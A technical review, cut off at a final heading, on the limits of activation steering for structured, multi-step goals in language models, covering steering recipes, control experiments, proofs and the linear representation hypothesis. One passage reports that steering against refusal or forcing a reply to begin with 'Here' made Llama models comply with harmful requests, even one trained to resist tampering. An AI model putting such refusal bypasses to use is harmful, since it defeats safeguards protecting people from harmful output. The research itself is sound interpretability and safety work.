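# Limits of linear steering for compositional and long-horizon goals

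## Steering vectors and structured goals: what is being asked

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by adding a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to its internal state while it runs, without changing the trained weights or the prompt. Researchers have used it to make language models more cautious, more flattering to the user, or more inclined to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. An answer can have more or less of any of these properties. Goals often have ordered parts instead, as in "Book the flight, then tell Ann what it cost", and it is hard to say what twice as much of such a goal would be. Whether a fixed vector can control a goal of this kind is therefore a separate question, and success in changing a model's tone is only weak evidence that it can.

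### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) divides this process into five steps. First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one an ID number. A lookup table then turns each ID into a vector, usually more than a thousand numbers long, and the model adds information about the token's position. Next, a stack of layers transforms the vectors and adds context from the rest of the text. The prediction head turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Finally, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

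Steering acts in the middle of this, among the layers. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for one token at layer l as

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

where a is the output of the attention part, which fetches information from this token and earlier ones, and f is the output of the feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a vector inserted at layer 12 stays in the sum unless some later layer happens to write its opposite. Attention also carries its effects forward to later tokens. One small insertion can therefore influence everything the model writes afterwards.

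### Making and using a steering vector

An early recipe, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needs only two prompts, one with the wanted quality and one with its opposite. It subtracts the activations of one from those of the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result while the model processes the user's prompt. A single pair brings its own accidents of wording along, so later work averages over many examples. The usual recipe is now the difference of means:

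v = (average h on examples with the trait) − (average h on examples without it)

While the model runs, h becomes h + αv, where α is the steering strength.

The experimenter still has to choose a layer, a strength and a set of tokens, and each choice affects the result. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer of four models with seven to eight billion parameters and found the best layers at 35 to 52 per cent of the depth in three of them and at 63 to 70 per cent in Qwen2.5. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes a strength beyond which the output degenerates, with probability concentrating on a few tokens or the text no longer depending on the prompt. The experimenter can apply the vector to anything from a few prompt tokens to every token the model reads or writes. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, found that steering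 four prompt tokens was enough to bring a concept into the answer, provided they had trained the vector for that purpose.

As a toy example, suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers per token. Three sentences about travel produce the activations (4, 2), (5, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (4, 2). Three sentences about other things produce (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is the first average minus the second, v = (3, 1).

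Suppose the model is halfway through an office email and its state is h = (1, 3). The prediction head uses the first number as the score for "flight" and the second as the score for "meeting", and gives each word a probability proportional to eˣ, where x is its score. Without steering, "flight" has a probability of 12 per cent and "meeting" 88 per cent. With α = 1, the state becomes (4, 4) and the two words are equally likely. With α = 2, the state becomes (7, 5) and the probability of "flight" rises to 88 per cent.

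The second number also went up, although the aim was not to increase meetings. The travel sentences happened to be higher there, and averaging picks up whatever differs between the two sets of examples. The gap between the two scores also moves by 2α whatever the email is about. In a real network, the later layers are not linear, so the same addition can have different effects in different contexts. The toy case therefore cannot show how much a fixed vector can do in a real network.

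### Probes, features, patches and adapters

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change relations between characters, and the probes did well on both OLMo and Gemma. The researchers then steered the models along the probe's direction. In OLMo, at higher strengths, this raised or lowered the share of such events as intended. In Gemma, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the share, and many of the stories became incoherent.

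A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, which researchers can add as a steering vector. They first have to find the feature they want, and Bao and colleagues note that the autoencoder may not contain it.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those recorded in another. A researcher might record activations while the model processes "Bob flies to Lisbon", insert them into a run on "Bob flies to Oslo", and check whether the destination changes. A patch copies all the information in the activations it transfers, so a successful patch shows where the relevant information is, but not that a single reusable direction could supply it.

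A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small trained addition to a weight matrix W. At rank one, it changes the output from Wx to Wx + b(a·x), so it adds direction b in proportion to how much of direction a the input x contains, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount for every input.

Most of this depends on some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent all concepts (the strong form) or some concepts (the weak form) as directions in activation space.

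### What makes a goal structured

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model gets this request: "Book Bob a trip to Lisbon, flight and hotel, for under 600 euros. If nothing fits the budget, ask before paying. Then email our colleague Ann what it cost."

The steps have to happen in order, because an email sent before the booking could only contain a guess. The request also includes a condition, and which branch applies depends on fares the assistant has not yet looked up. ("If the key is missing, fetch it first" has the same form.) The request assigns people to roles, so an assistant that emails Bob about Ann's trip uses the right words but gets the roles wrong. The goal also has to persist. If the flight costs 380 euros at step four, the hotel at step nine can cost no more than 220, and by then several pages of search results separate the budget from the decision. A structured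 goal is one whose parts are related, for example by order, condition or who does what to whom, and which must hold over several steps.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) builds a direction for Paris from sentences about the city minus a neutral baseline, and measures its effect by whether Paris words become more likely relative to Tokyo words. A comparable "travel" direction would make the assistant more likely to mention flights and hotels. If the request were vague, such as "sort out Bob's week", it might lead the assistant to look for flights. But the direction would be averaged over many travel texts. Ann flies in some and Bob in others, and some mention the cost before the booking and others after. Those differences largely cancel, leaving what travel texts have in common, so the 600 euros, the order and the two names would have to come from elsewhere.

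A better-chosen contrast might solve part of this problem. A researcher could collect pairs of texts that differ only in who travels and who gets the email, so that the difference of means is related to roles. It might still capture only that Bob's name comes first, and the researcher would have to test it on new names and new sentences to find out. Better pairs also do not obviously solve the problem of timing. A push towards booking that helps at step six gets in the way at step ten, when the trip is paid for and the email is due.

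### Grades of control

The claim that a vector "controls a goal" can mean very different things. Placing each result on a scale like this one makes the evidence easier to compare.

| Grade of control | In the trip example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or style | The assistant talks about travel, or writes more briskly | Word counts, ratings of tone |
| Disposition | It becomes thriftier, or readier to ask before paying | A tendency across many unrelated requests |
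| Choice among existing goals | It looks for flights instead of summarising the inbox | A different action, carried out competently |
| Content of a plan | Lisbon and not Oslo; Ann gets the email and not Bob | The intended detail changes and the others stay put |
| Sustained pursuit | The total stays under 600 euros and Ann gets the true figure | The state of the bookings and the inbox at the end |

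Control at one grade does not guarantee control at the next. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose correctly among three existing goals: use a tool, ask for missing information, or decline because no suitable tool existed. Where the right decision was to ask or decline, a scripted next turn supplied the missing information or tool, and the researchers checked whether the model then made the right tool call. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method slightly beat a prompt on the opening decision (42.0 per cent to 40.5) but did clearly worse once the follow-up counted (16.25 per cent to 24.5).

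How detailed a goal is also differs from how structured it is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets targets at three levels: what to express (such as autonomy), how to express it (through self-directed choice), and an exact wording (the answer must include "self-authored"). Difference-of-means vectors worked for the first two levels but almost never produced the required wording. A required word involves no order, conditions or roles, so a method can fail on a detailed goal even when the goal has no such structure.

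### Selecting and specifying

Selecting a goal means switching on a goal or skill that the network already has, while specifying a goal means supplying the content of a new one. For example, a vector that causes the assistant to start booking flights selects a goal. A vector would specify a goal if it conveyed "Bob, Lisbon, 600 euros, then Ann" to a model whose prompt contained none of those details.

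Selecting a skill is easy to confuse with specifying a goal, because a selected skill can be elaborate. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how researchers distilled vectors from worked examples in a prompt and found that injecting such a vector made the model perform the task without the examples. The model's weights already contained the ability to do the task, and the vector only activated it. Similarly, when the trip request is in the prompt and a vector raises the rate of completed bookings, the prompt specifies the goal and the vector at most strengthens it.

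A test of whether a vector can specify a goal must leave that goal out of the prompt. Cai and colleagues ran such a test with simple writing rules. They extracted vectors from runs in which the model was given an instruction, then applied them while the model answered new questions without the instruction. No vector on any of their three models produced an answer ending with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", but vectors were much more successful at getting the models to write in lowercase.

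Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached a related conclusion from tests of 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked as well as prompting for personality traits but much worse for impersonating people such as Marie Curie. They infer that steering can shift dispositions but struggles to add knowledge. That inference is a little hasty, because the same model plays public figures well when prompted and so presumably already has the facts. Steering may instead have failed to select something with many parts. A steering vector has several thousand numbers, so it has room to encode much more than an on/off switch, but it is uncertain whether the later layers can decode that content.

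### What a fair test needs

A steered model may behave differently because of the chosen direction or just because the intervention disturbed it. The standard check is a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found that random vectors left a combined score for analogies at about 3.22, while the real vector raised it to 3.94. But in the story experiment by Jung and colleagues, a random direction by itself lowered the share of relationship events at high strengths, so comparing only with the unsteered model would have been misleading.

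Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution departs from another). They also point out that a random direction is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to the chosen vector, so outperforming it shows only that an arbitrary direction would not work as well. A stricter control is a vector rebuilt after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. When they steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, none of 320 random directions had a larger effect than the real vector, but 4 of 320 shuffled ones did, and all four pointed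 largely the same way as the real one. Raj used all three kinds of control across 109 steering settings, and the average effect of each kind was near zero. For a structured goal, the most informative control would probably be a vector for the same goal with the roles or the order reversed.

The next requirement is a comparison with a prompt that describes the same goal in words. This shows whether the model can do the task at all, and without it a steering failure is hard to interpret. On the longer tool-using conversations in Cai and colleagues, the best steering method on Qwen3-8B scored 10.5 per cent and the prompt scored 9.5 per cent, so the model mostly failed the task with either method.

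Steering can also severely damage the output. In Bas and Novak's experiments, coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) accounts for this by comparing methods at equal coherence. Raj instead allowed only steering strengths that kept the loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a budget of one, three or five percentage points. With a one-point budget, 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable strength except zero. With a three-point budget, 55 had a usable nonzero strength. Even then, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school arithmetic problems that the budget did not cover, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

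Steering seems to harm arithmetic especially. Accuracy on a small version of the same test fell by 68 to 90 points when Bao and colleagues applied trained vectors to every token, and by 18 to 29 points when they steered only a few prompt tokens. This matters for structured goals because keeping a running total under 600 euros takes several steps of arithmetic. If a steered assistant overspends, the vector may have failed to convey the budget, or it may have conveyed the budget but damaged the model's ability to add. Checking only whether the trip came in under budget would not show which happened.

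## Proofs about what a fixed vector can and cannot do

Some proofs show that a fixed vector cannot produce even a very simple conditional rule, while others show that vectors alone can make a frozen network compute almost any function. Both kinds of proof are correct. Their conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the layers that come after the vector.

### The key and the gate

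An agent in a maze should go left if it has no key and right if it has one. Its margin is its score for "left" minus its score for "right", so it goes left when the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is +1 in both situations, so the agent always goes left. Suppose also that the network computes the margin linearly, as w·h for some fixed w. As in the office email example, adding αv to h shifts the margin by the same amount, αw·v, in every state. A shift of −2 turns both margins into −1, and the agent then always goes right. Because the two margins start equal and shift equally, no vector at any strength can flip the sign of only one.

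The same shift would have worked if the margins had started at different values, such as +3 without the key and +1 with it. A shift of −2 then gives +1 and −1, which is the rule we wanted. With a linear readout, a vector can move the threshold, but the network must already rank the situations in the right order.

Now add one gated unit. Write relu(x) for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let

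margin = 1 − 2·relu(g + k − 1)

where k is 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 if it does not, and g is the component that the vector sets.

| g | Margin without the key | Margin with the key | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | Always left |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | Left without the key, right with it |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | Always right |

Any g between 0.5 and 1.5 produces the rule. The vector still adds the same amount in both situations, but the unit combines that amount with k before applying its threshold. The vector therefore selects a condition that the network already computes rather than supplying a new one. For every g, the margin with the key is at most the margin without it, so no strength gives the opposite rule (right without a key, left with one).

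A gate also helps with timing. If the agent picks up the key halfway through, k changes, and the same fixed vector now sends it right instead of left. In the trip example, a push towards booking could likewise switch off after payment, provided the network keeps track of the payment and a later unit combines that record with the push.

The gated feed-forward layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen compute two projections of the state, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the two together. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out how small changes affect such a layer. A shift Δh in the input adds WΔh at each gate, and its effect on the output depends on how far the current text has opened the gate. A small change to the weights adds ΔW·h at the same place, and this term varies with the text. A fixed vector's effect can therefore vary with the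 text, but training can also change what opens the gates. The calculation is exact only for very small changes to a single layer, and steering often uses large changes.

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies networks with random, frozen weights, where training adjusts only the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. If the hidden layer is wide enough, such a network can, with high probability, approximate any function in a broad class. Recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves, can be trained the same way to approximate whole trajectories of a smooth system over a finite time. A steering vector v acts as a bias, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv and Wv is constant, so a constant input can in principle produce behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

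However, these networks have no attention, and training adjusts each bias separately. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers but has 14,336 units in each feed-forward layer, so a vector cannot set all the units independently. A proof that suitable biases exist also gives no reason to expect a difference of means to find them.

### A constant shift against one that depends on the input

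The case without a gate has a close counterpart in a real model. In-context learning means learning a task from worked examples in the prompt, and a task vector is a vector that replaces those examples. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) added a task vector at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where only a linear readout remains.

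The researchers compared a constant vector with a linear map that computes the shift from the model's current state. The constant vector was the difference between the model's mean state with examples in the prompt and its mean state without them, taken over 256 unlabelled queries. Across eight text-classification tests, accuracy was 55.72 per cent with the constant vector, 75.21 with the linear map, and 77.74 with a small two-layer network in place of the map. The model scored 63.48 per cent without steering or examples and 82.66 with the examples in its prompt.

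The constant vector scored 55.72, below the 63.48 scored with no steering. At the final layer, a constant vector can only add a fixed amount to each label's score, so it gives every film review the same push towards "positive", whatever the reviewer wrote. The zero vector is also constant and is equivalent to no steering, so 55.72 is not the best score a constant vector can get. Kwon and colleagues chose their constant to minimise the squared distance to the states with examples rather than to maximise accuracy. The linear map also has nearly 17 million entries, while the vector has 4,096. The gap of almost 20 points between them therefore reflects the averaging method and the size of the map as well as the restriction to a constant.

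Two older methods, which use 32 labelled examples to choose a layer for each task and insert one vector there, reached 66.75 and 70.75 per cent on the same tests. Inserting the vector at an earlier layer lets it act on later gates, although the labelled examples may also have helped.

Multi-step problems are harder even for a shift that depends on the input. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 22.33 per cent without examples and 49.67 per cent with them. Applying the linear map at every generated token raised accuracy to 28.56 per cent, less than a quarter of the gain from examples. Applying it only at the first token gave no gain.

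*Steer Like the LLM* examines how instructions in a prompt change a model's activations. An instruction would be equivalent to a constant steering vector if it shifted the activations along a single direction and with the same strength at every token. However, the measured strength varied considerably from token to token.

### One vector as one example

A prompt with worked examples might read "hot → cold, up → down, dark →". To make a task vector, researchers can record the model's internal state at the last arrow and insert it at the arrow of a new prompt with no examples, such as "big →". Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that the inserted vector works as a single example blended from all the original ones. They show how such a blend arises in a simplified transformer, and this leads to a sharp limit on what the vector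 can do.

In the simplified setting, the model sees pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and has to work out the matrix W for which y = Wx. One attention layer forms the estimate

W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix that maps a query q to y(x·q), a multiple of y. A sum of many terms can map different queries to different directions, but a task vector contains only one blended pair, x̄ and ȳ. The estimate therefore reduces to ȳx̄ᵀ, and every answer is a multiple of ȳ, with the query affecting only its size and sign.

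A rank-one matrix W cannot carry out a two-way mapping, such as one that turns "a" into "A" and "A" into "a", unless the mapping is the identity or negation. Suppose W sends x to y and y back to x. All outputs of W lie on one line, so x and y both lie on it, and y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is either 1, which gives the identity (y = x), or −1, which gives negation (y = −x).

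Dong and colleagues then tested two-way tasks on Llama-7B, with ten examples per prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Task vector, forwards only | Task vector, backwards only | Task vector, both ways | Examples in the prompt, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| English to Italian | 78 | 74 | 47 | 70 |
| Present tense to gerund | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
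| Singular to plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| Present tense to past | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |

On the letter task, the steered model could produce the right letter but could not determine which case to use, so it scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With ordinary examples, the model often but not always solved the two-way task (see the last row). Task vectors did well on copying letters (98 per cent) and fairly well on antonyms (73 per cent). Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two permitted mappings, y = x and y = −x respectively.

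The antonym result is weaker support than it looks, because "give the opposite" is the same instruction whether the input is "happy" or "sad". A vector that selected this skill would succeed whether or not the model represents "sad" as the negative of "happy".

The theory also describes a model very different from Llama. The model has attention without the softmax function, no feed-forward layers, and position labels that never overlap, and it is trained on random regression problems. The theory identifies weights at which training could converge, but doesn't show that training reaches them. Dong and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to real models, and support this with maps of how information flows between tokens in a Llama model. A deep network has gates in the layers after the vector is inserted, and one of them could in principle check the case of the letter.

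In another experiment, they gave Llama-13B prompts with one to four examples and inserted a separate vector at every arrow, which should remove a rank-one limit. Accuracy on two-way tasks rose by only 1.3 to 2.1 points over a single vector, so something besides rank probably contributes to the failure.

### Prefixes and low-rank adapters

Prefix-tuning places trained vectors ahead of the text at every layer, where later tokens can attend to them as if they were words. The effect is closer to steering than this description suggests. As Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show, a prefix of one vector changes the output of an attention head at token i from tᵢ to

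(1 − pᵢ)tᵢ + pᵢu

where u is a fixed vector and pᵢ is the share of attention that token i gives to the prefix. The prefix thus adds one fixed direction, like a steering vector, but in an amount that varies with the token.

Within a layer, a prefix can only reduce a token's attention to each part of the text by the same proportion, so it cannot change which part gets more. If a token puts 60 per cent of its attention on "Lisbon" and 30 per cent on "Oslo", a prefix that takes half of the token's attention leaves 30 per cent on "Lisbon" and 15 per cent on "Oslo".

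A steering vector added before the layer has a little more freedom. Attention from token i to token j depends on a score xᵢᵀHxⱼ, where H comes from the trained weights. With v added to every token, the score becomes (xᵢ + v)ᵀH(xⱼ + v). Softmax ignores whatever is the same for all j, which leaves

xᵢᵀHxⱼ + vᵀHxⱼ

if we set aside normalisation and position. The new term depends on j alone. A vector can make every token attend more to "Ann", but it cannot add the rule that the email step should attend to Ann and the hotel step to Bob, because that would need a new term containing both i and j. Petrov and colleagues derive a similar limit for a prefix's effect on the next attention layer, whereas full fine-tuning can change H. For goals that assign roles, this is probably the most relevant of the limits here. Depth weakens it, since the nonlinear layers in between can build new pairings out of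 what the vector adds.

Their experiments with toy transformers fit the distinction between selecting and specifying. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy, while a prefix reached 0. When the model was originally trained on four tasks (both sorting orders, adding one, and adding two), a prefix could select any of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix combined two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93 per cent accuracy. It reached only 1 per cent on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. On that counting task, a rank-one adapter in the feed-forward layers of a four-layer model reached 92 per cent, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters reached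 0.

Limited capacity in the vectors does not explain why the prefix failed. Petrov and colleagues also construct a transformer in which a single vector stores a complete lookup table, with one number for the answer to each possible input token. They designed the network's layers to read the table, and pretrained models do not work this way. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) draws the same contrast between designed and pretrained transformers. Trained prompt vectors can approximate a very wide class of functions when the transformer is designed for them, but with a fixed pretrained layer they cannot fit certain datasets of two examples that share a token. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough for the positive result, but the proof does not show that training would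 find the prefix.

Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that the network does not need to be specially designed. Given the right prompt vectors, one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function that does not change too abruptly. Each prompt vector represents one point where the function's value is known. The query attends most to the nearest points, and the output is a weighted average of their values.

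This construction depends on having many vectors. With a single prompt vector, the average contains one value, so the output is the same for every query. For a function that varies along four dimensions and has a bounded slope, the paper's formula implies that cutting the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many vectors, which must also be larger. The result does not conflict with the limit on attention, because the text here is a single token, so there is no attention between words to rearrange.

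*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the view that prefixes leave attention patterns unchanged. In real language models, prefixes changed these patterns substantially, and more so when the prefix was long compared with the text, although the prefixes still performed badly. Much of this is compatible with the algebra, because a long prefix can take most of a token's attention and alter which words receive attention in later layers, while the ratio of attention on "Lisbon" to attention on "Oslo" stays fixed in the layer where the prefix first acts.

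Longer prefixes can also add more new directions than low-rank adapters can to the values an attention layer passes along (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026, *ReasonCACHE*). A low-rank adapter acts only on the tokens in the text, so it can add no more directions than its rank, and no more than the number of independent directions among those tokens. A prefix of m vectors can add m directions if the space has enough unused dimensions. A prefix of 100 vectors can therefore add more directions than an adapter of rank 8, while one prefix vector and a rank-one adapter can normally add one each.

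In their experiments, a trained prefix brought Qwen2.5-7B to 41.92 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ahead of both an adapter and full fine-tuning. On the AIME mathematics competition it gave no improvement over the untrained model's 13 per cent or so. (Even single trained vectors can recover some reasoning gains, which belongs with the later evidence on trained modules.)

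This is consistent with the counting experiment. The theorem covers only the values in one attention layer for one fixed text, while Petrov and colleagues' successful adapter was in the feed-forward layers. Having more directions available also does not guarantee that each token receives the right one. A steering vector is closer to a prefix of length one than to a prefix of length one hundred, so the success of long prefixes transfers poorly to it.

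The word "steering" can mislead in a similar way. In most of their paper, Adila and colleagues use it for a trained map that computes a different shift for each state. On average, that map came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 per cent of the parameters. They also prove that such a map and a weight update, both far less restricted than a fixed vector, can each express functions that the other cannot. Their proof covers one block with its features held fixed. The block outputs its input x plus computed features F(x). A linear map placed after the block acts on the sum of the two, while a change to the block's output weights adjusts only the features.

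### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt gives exactly the activations that steering produces. One might expect such a prompt to exist if a vector worked like a hidden instruction.

Part of the reason is that only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. If prompts could reach only the whole numbers, a random shift such as 0.37 would land between them. But a difference of means is computed from the same network's activations rather than drawn at random, so it might conceivably lead from one prompt's state to another's.

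To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two states as a function of the network's weights. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with probability zero. The proof therefore needs only one choice of weights for which the states differ. Even a vector built to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

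This proof describes a deep transformer more closely than the others in this section. It allows many layers, ordinary attention, and weights after a finite amount of training. It assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues do not settle in theory whether the result holds with rounding, but a model stored at 4-bit precision behaved the same way in their tests.

The theorem implies much less about behaviour. A shift of one part in a billion would break exact equality without changing a word of the output, and different internal states can lead to the same answer. The theorem therefore does not show that steering produces behaviour no prompt could produce. If the states that prompts produce lie along curved paths, it also does not establish how far steering in a straight line departs from them.

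In some of the experiments, prompting and steering produced similar behaviour from different internal states. With 32 or 64 examples of compliance in its prompt, Llama-3.2-1B began to answer harmful requests, as it did when steered against refusal, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A cruder method, forcing the answer to begin with "Here", raised compliance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 3.8 to 92.8 per cent on a word-matching test, and steering raised it to 99.0 per cent. On a version trained to resist internal tampering, forcing the first word had no effect, while steering still reached 91.0 per cent. Another prompt might have worked on that version, since the failure of one is weak evidence that all would fail.

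For the trip request, a state close to the one that follows "Bob, Lisbon, 600 euros" might be enough to guide the booking. Mishra and colleagues leave such near matches to future work, but one of their tests gives a hint. They reconstructed a prompt from the steered states by replacing each steered activation with the nearest one that a real token could produce. In most cases they recovered the original prompt word for word, even at high steering strengths. However, the vectors they tested controlled refusal and an "evil" persona, and carried no specific details like those in the trip request.

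## The linear representation hypothesis and the geometry of activations

A vector can convey "Bob, Lisbon, 600 euros" only if the network stores such details in a form that addition can change. The usual reason for expecting this is the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers use that name for three different claims and often cite evidence for one as support for another.

### Storing, reading and changing

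A network stores a concept linearly if the concept's presence adds a fixed direction to the activations. A probe can read the concept linearly if a weighted sum of the activations gives the concept's strength. An experimenter can change the concept linearly if adding a direction to the activations makes the model behave as though the concept were more or less present.

The direction used to read a feature from a model's state may be the wrong one to add to change that feature. Suppose the state holds two numbers, and each unit of travel adds (1, 0) to it while each unit of formality adds (1, 1). A text with travel t and formality f then has the state (t + f, f). The probe (1, −1) recovers travel exactly, because (t + f) − f = t. But adding (1, −1) to the state raises travel by 2 and lowers formality by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises travel alone, though it would make a poor probe for travel because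 it reads t + f.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the directions for storing and reading the same concept can be almost perpendicular, although they must nearly coincide if both vectors have lengths close to 1. A similar difference between the two directions might explain why the probe's direction steered OLMo as intended but not Gemma in the story experiment by Jung and colleagues.

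*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes another way that the direction a probe detects could differ from the one that most affects the model's output. An attention layer might copy information about the previous word into the current word's state along a new direction. A probe for toxic text could then detect the copy, while the model's next word depended more on the original. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a plausible case, not a finding.

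A difference of means should come closer to the direction that stores the concept, because it averages what the concept adds to the activations. But it also includes whatever else differs between the two sets of examples, as in the office email. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) connects this contamination with superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

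### The strong and weak forms

Lewis Smith's 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* helped distinguish the strong form of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from the weak form (some are). One counterexample would refute the strong form, but the weak form is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features they meant.

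*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists 11 papers with supporting examples and 6 with counterexamples. The supporting examples include the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the Golden Gate Bridge. The counterexamples include circles for weekdays, spirals for numbers and, in recurrent networks, concentric shells for a token's position. The counts matter little, because one counterexample would refute the strong form of the hypothesis and one supporting example satisfies the weak form. More than thirty other papers on the list assume the hypothesis to justify a method, often steering.

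The result can also depend on how a researcher defines the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at classifying discs as black or white, but reached 99 per cent when classifying them as "mine" or "yours". Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and set of inputs at a time. Later evidence shows that a direction's meaning can even change during a conversation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

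The evidence for relations between things is mixed. For pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, a linear map takes the model's state for one to its state for the other. For rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive, researchers did not find such a map. Even where a map exists, it supports steering less than the word "linear" suggests, because it multiplies the state by a matrix and so changes the state for France differently from the state for Peru.

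The best-known theory supporting linearity shows that a suitable way of measuring angles can account for how concepts are stored, read and changed. Unrelated concepts are perpendicular under this measure. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that this appeals to people who steer models because, in the ideal case, pushing on one concept leaves the others unchanged. But the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model scores the next word, while steering usually works best in the middle layers. The experimental evidence for perpendicular concepts is also weaker than it first seemed, since random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway.

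### How many features fit

Networks have a good practical reason to store information as directions. Most layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. Garg and colleagues settle the separate question of whether enough directions fit.

Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active in any one text, and d the number of dimensions. A linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to how far their directions overlap. With k features active, these errors can add up to k times the overlap. To keep the total below ε, each overlap has to be below ε/k. Among m random directions, the largest overlap is roughly √(log m / d), so the number of dimensions needed is about

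d ≈ k² log m / ε²

Garg and colleagues prove that no other linear arrangement can do much better. About k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if a nonlinear algorithm does the reading, a result known since 2006. Linear reading therefore needs roughly k² dimensions, compared with roughly k for nonlinear reading.

For example, suppose each feature ranges from −1 to 1 and the error must stay below 0.5, which is enough to tell a feature that is off from one that is fully on. By the formula in their proof, about 3,600 dimensions suffice for a million features if no more than four are active at once, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. Going from a million features to a trillion would only about double the number of dimensions needed, but allowing eight active features instead of four would quadruple it.

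These figures are for the worst case, in which all the errors add up in the same direction, so a real network can probably manage with less. They still suggest that the difficulty would come from having many features active at once. A model has plenty of room for many directions, including one for Lisbon and one for Bob, but a request with two people, a city, a budget and a condition activates many features together. Adding a threshold to the probe, as a single unit does, barely improves the bound. Several layers in a row could in principle run a nonlinear algorithm, but the theorem does not show whether they do.

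### Weekdays on a circle

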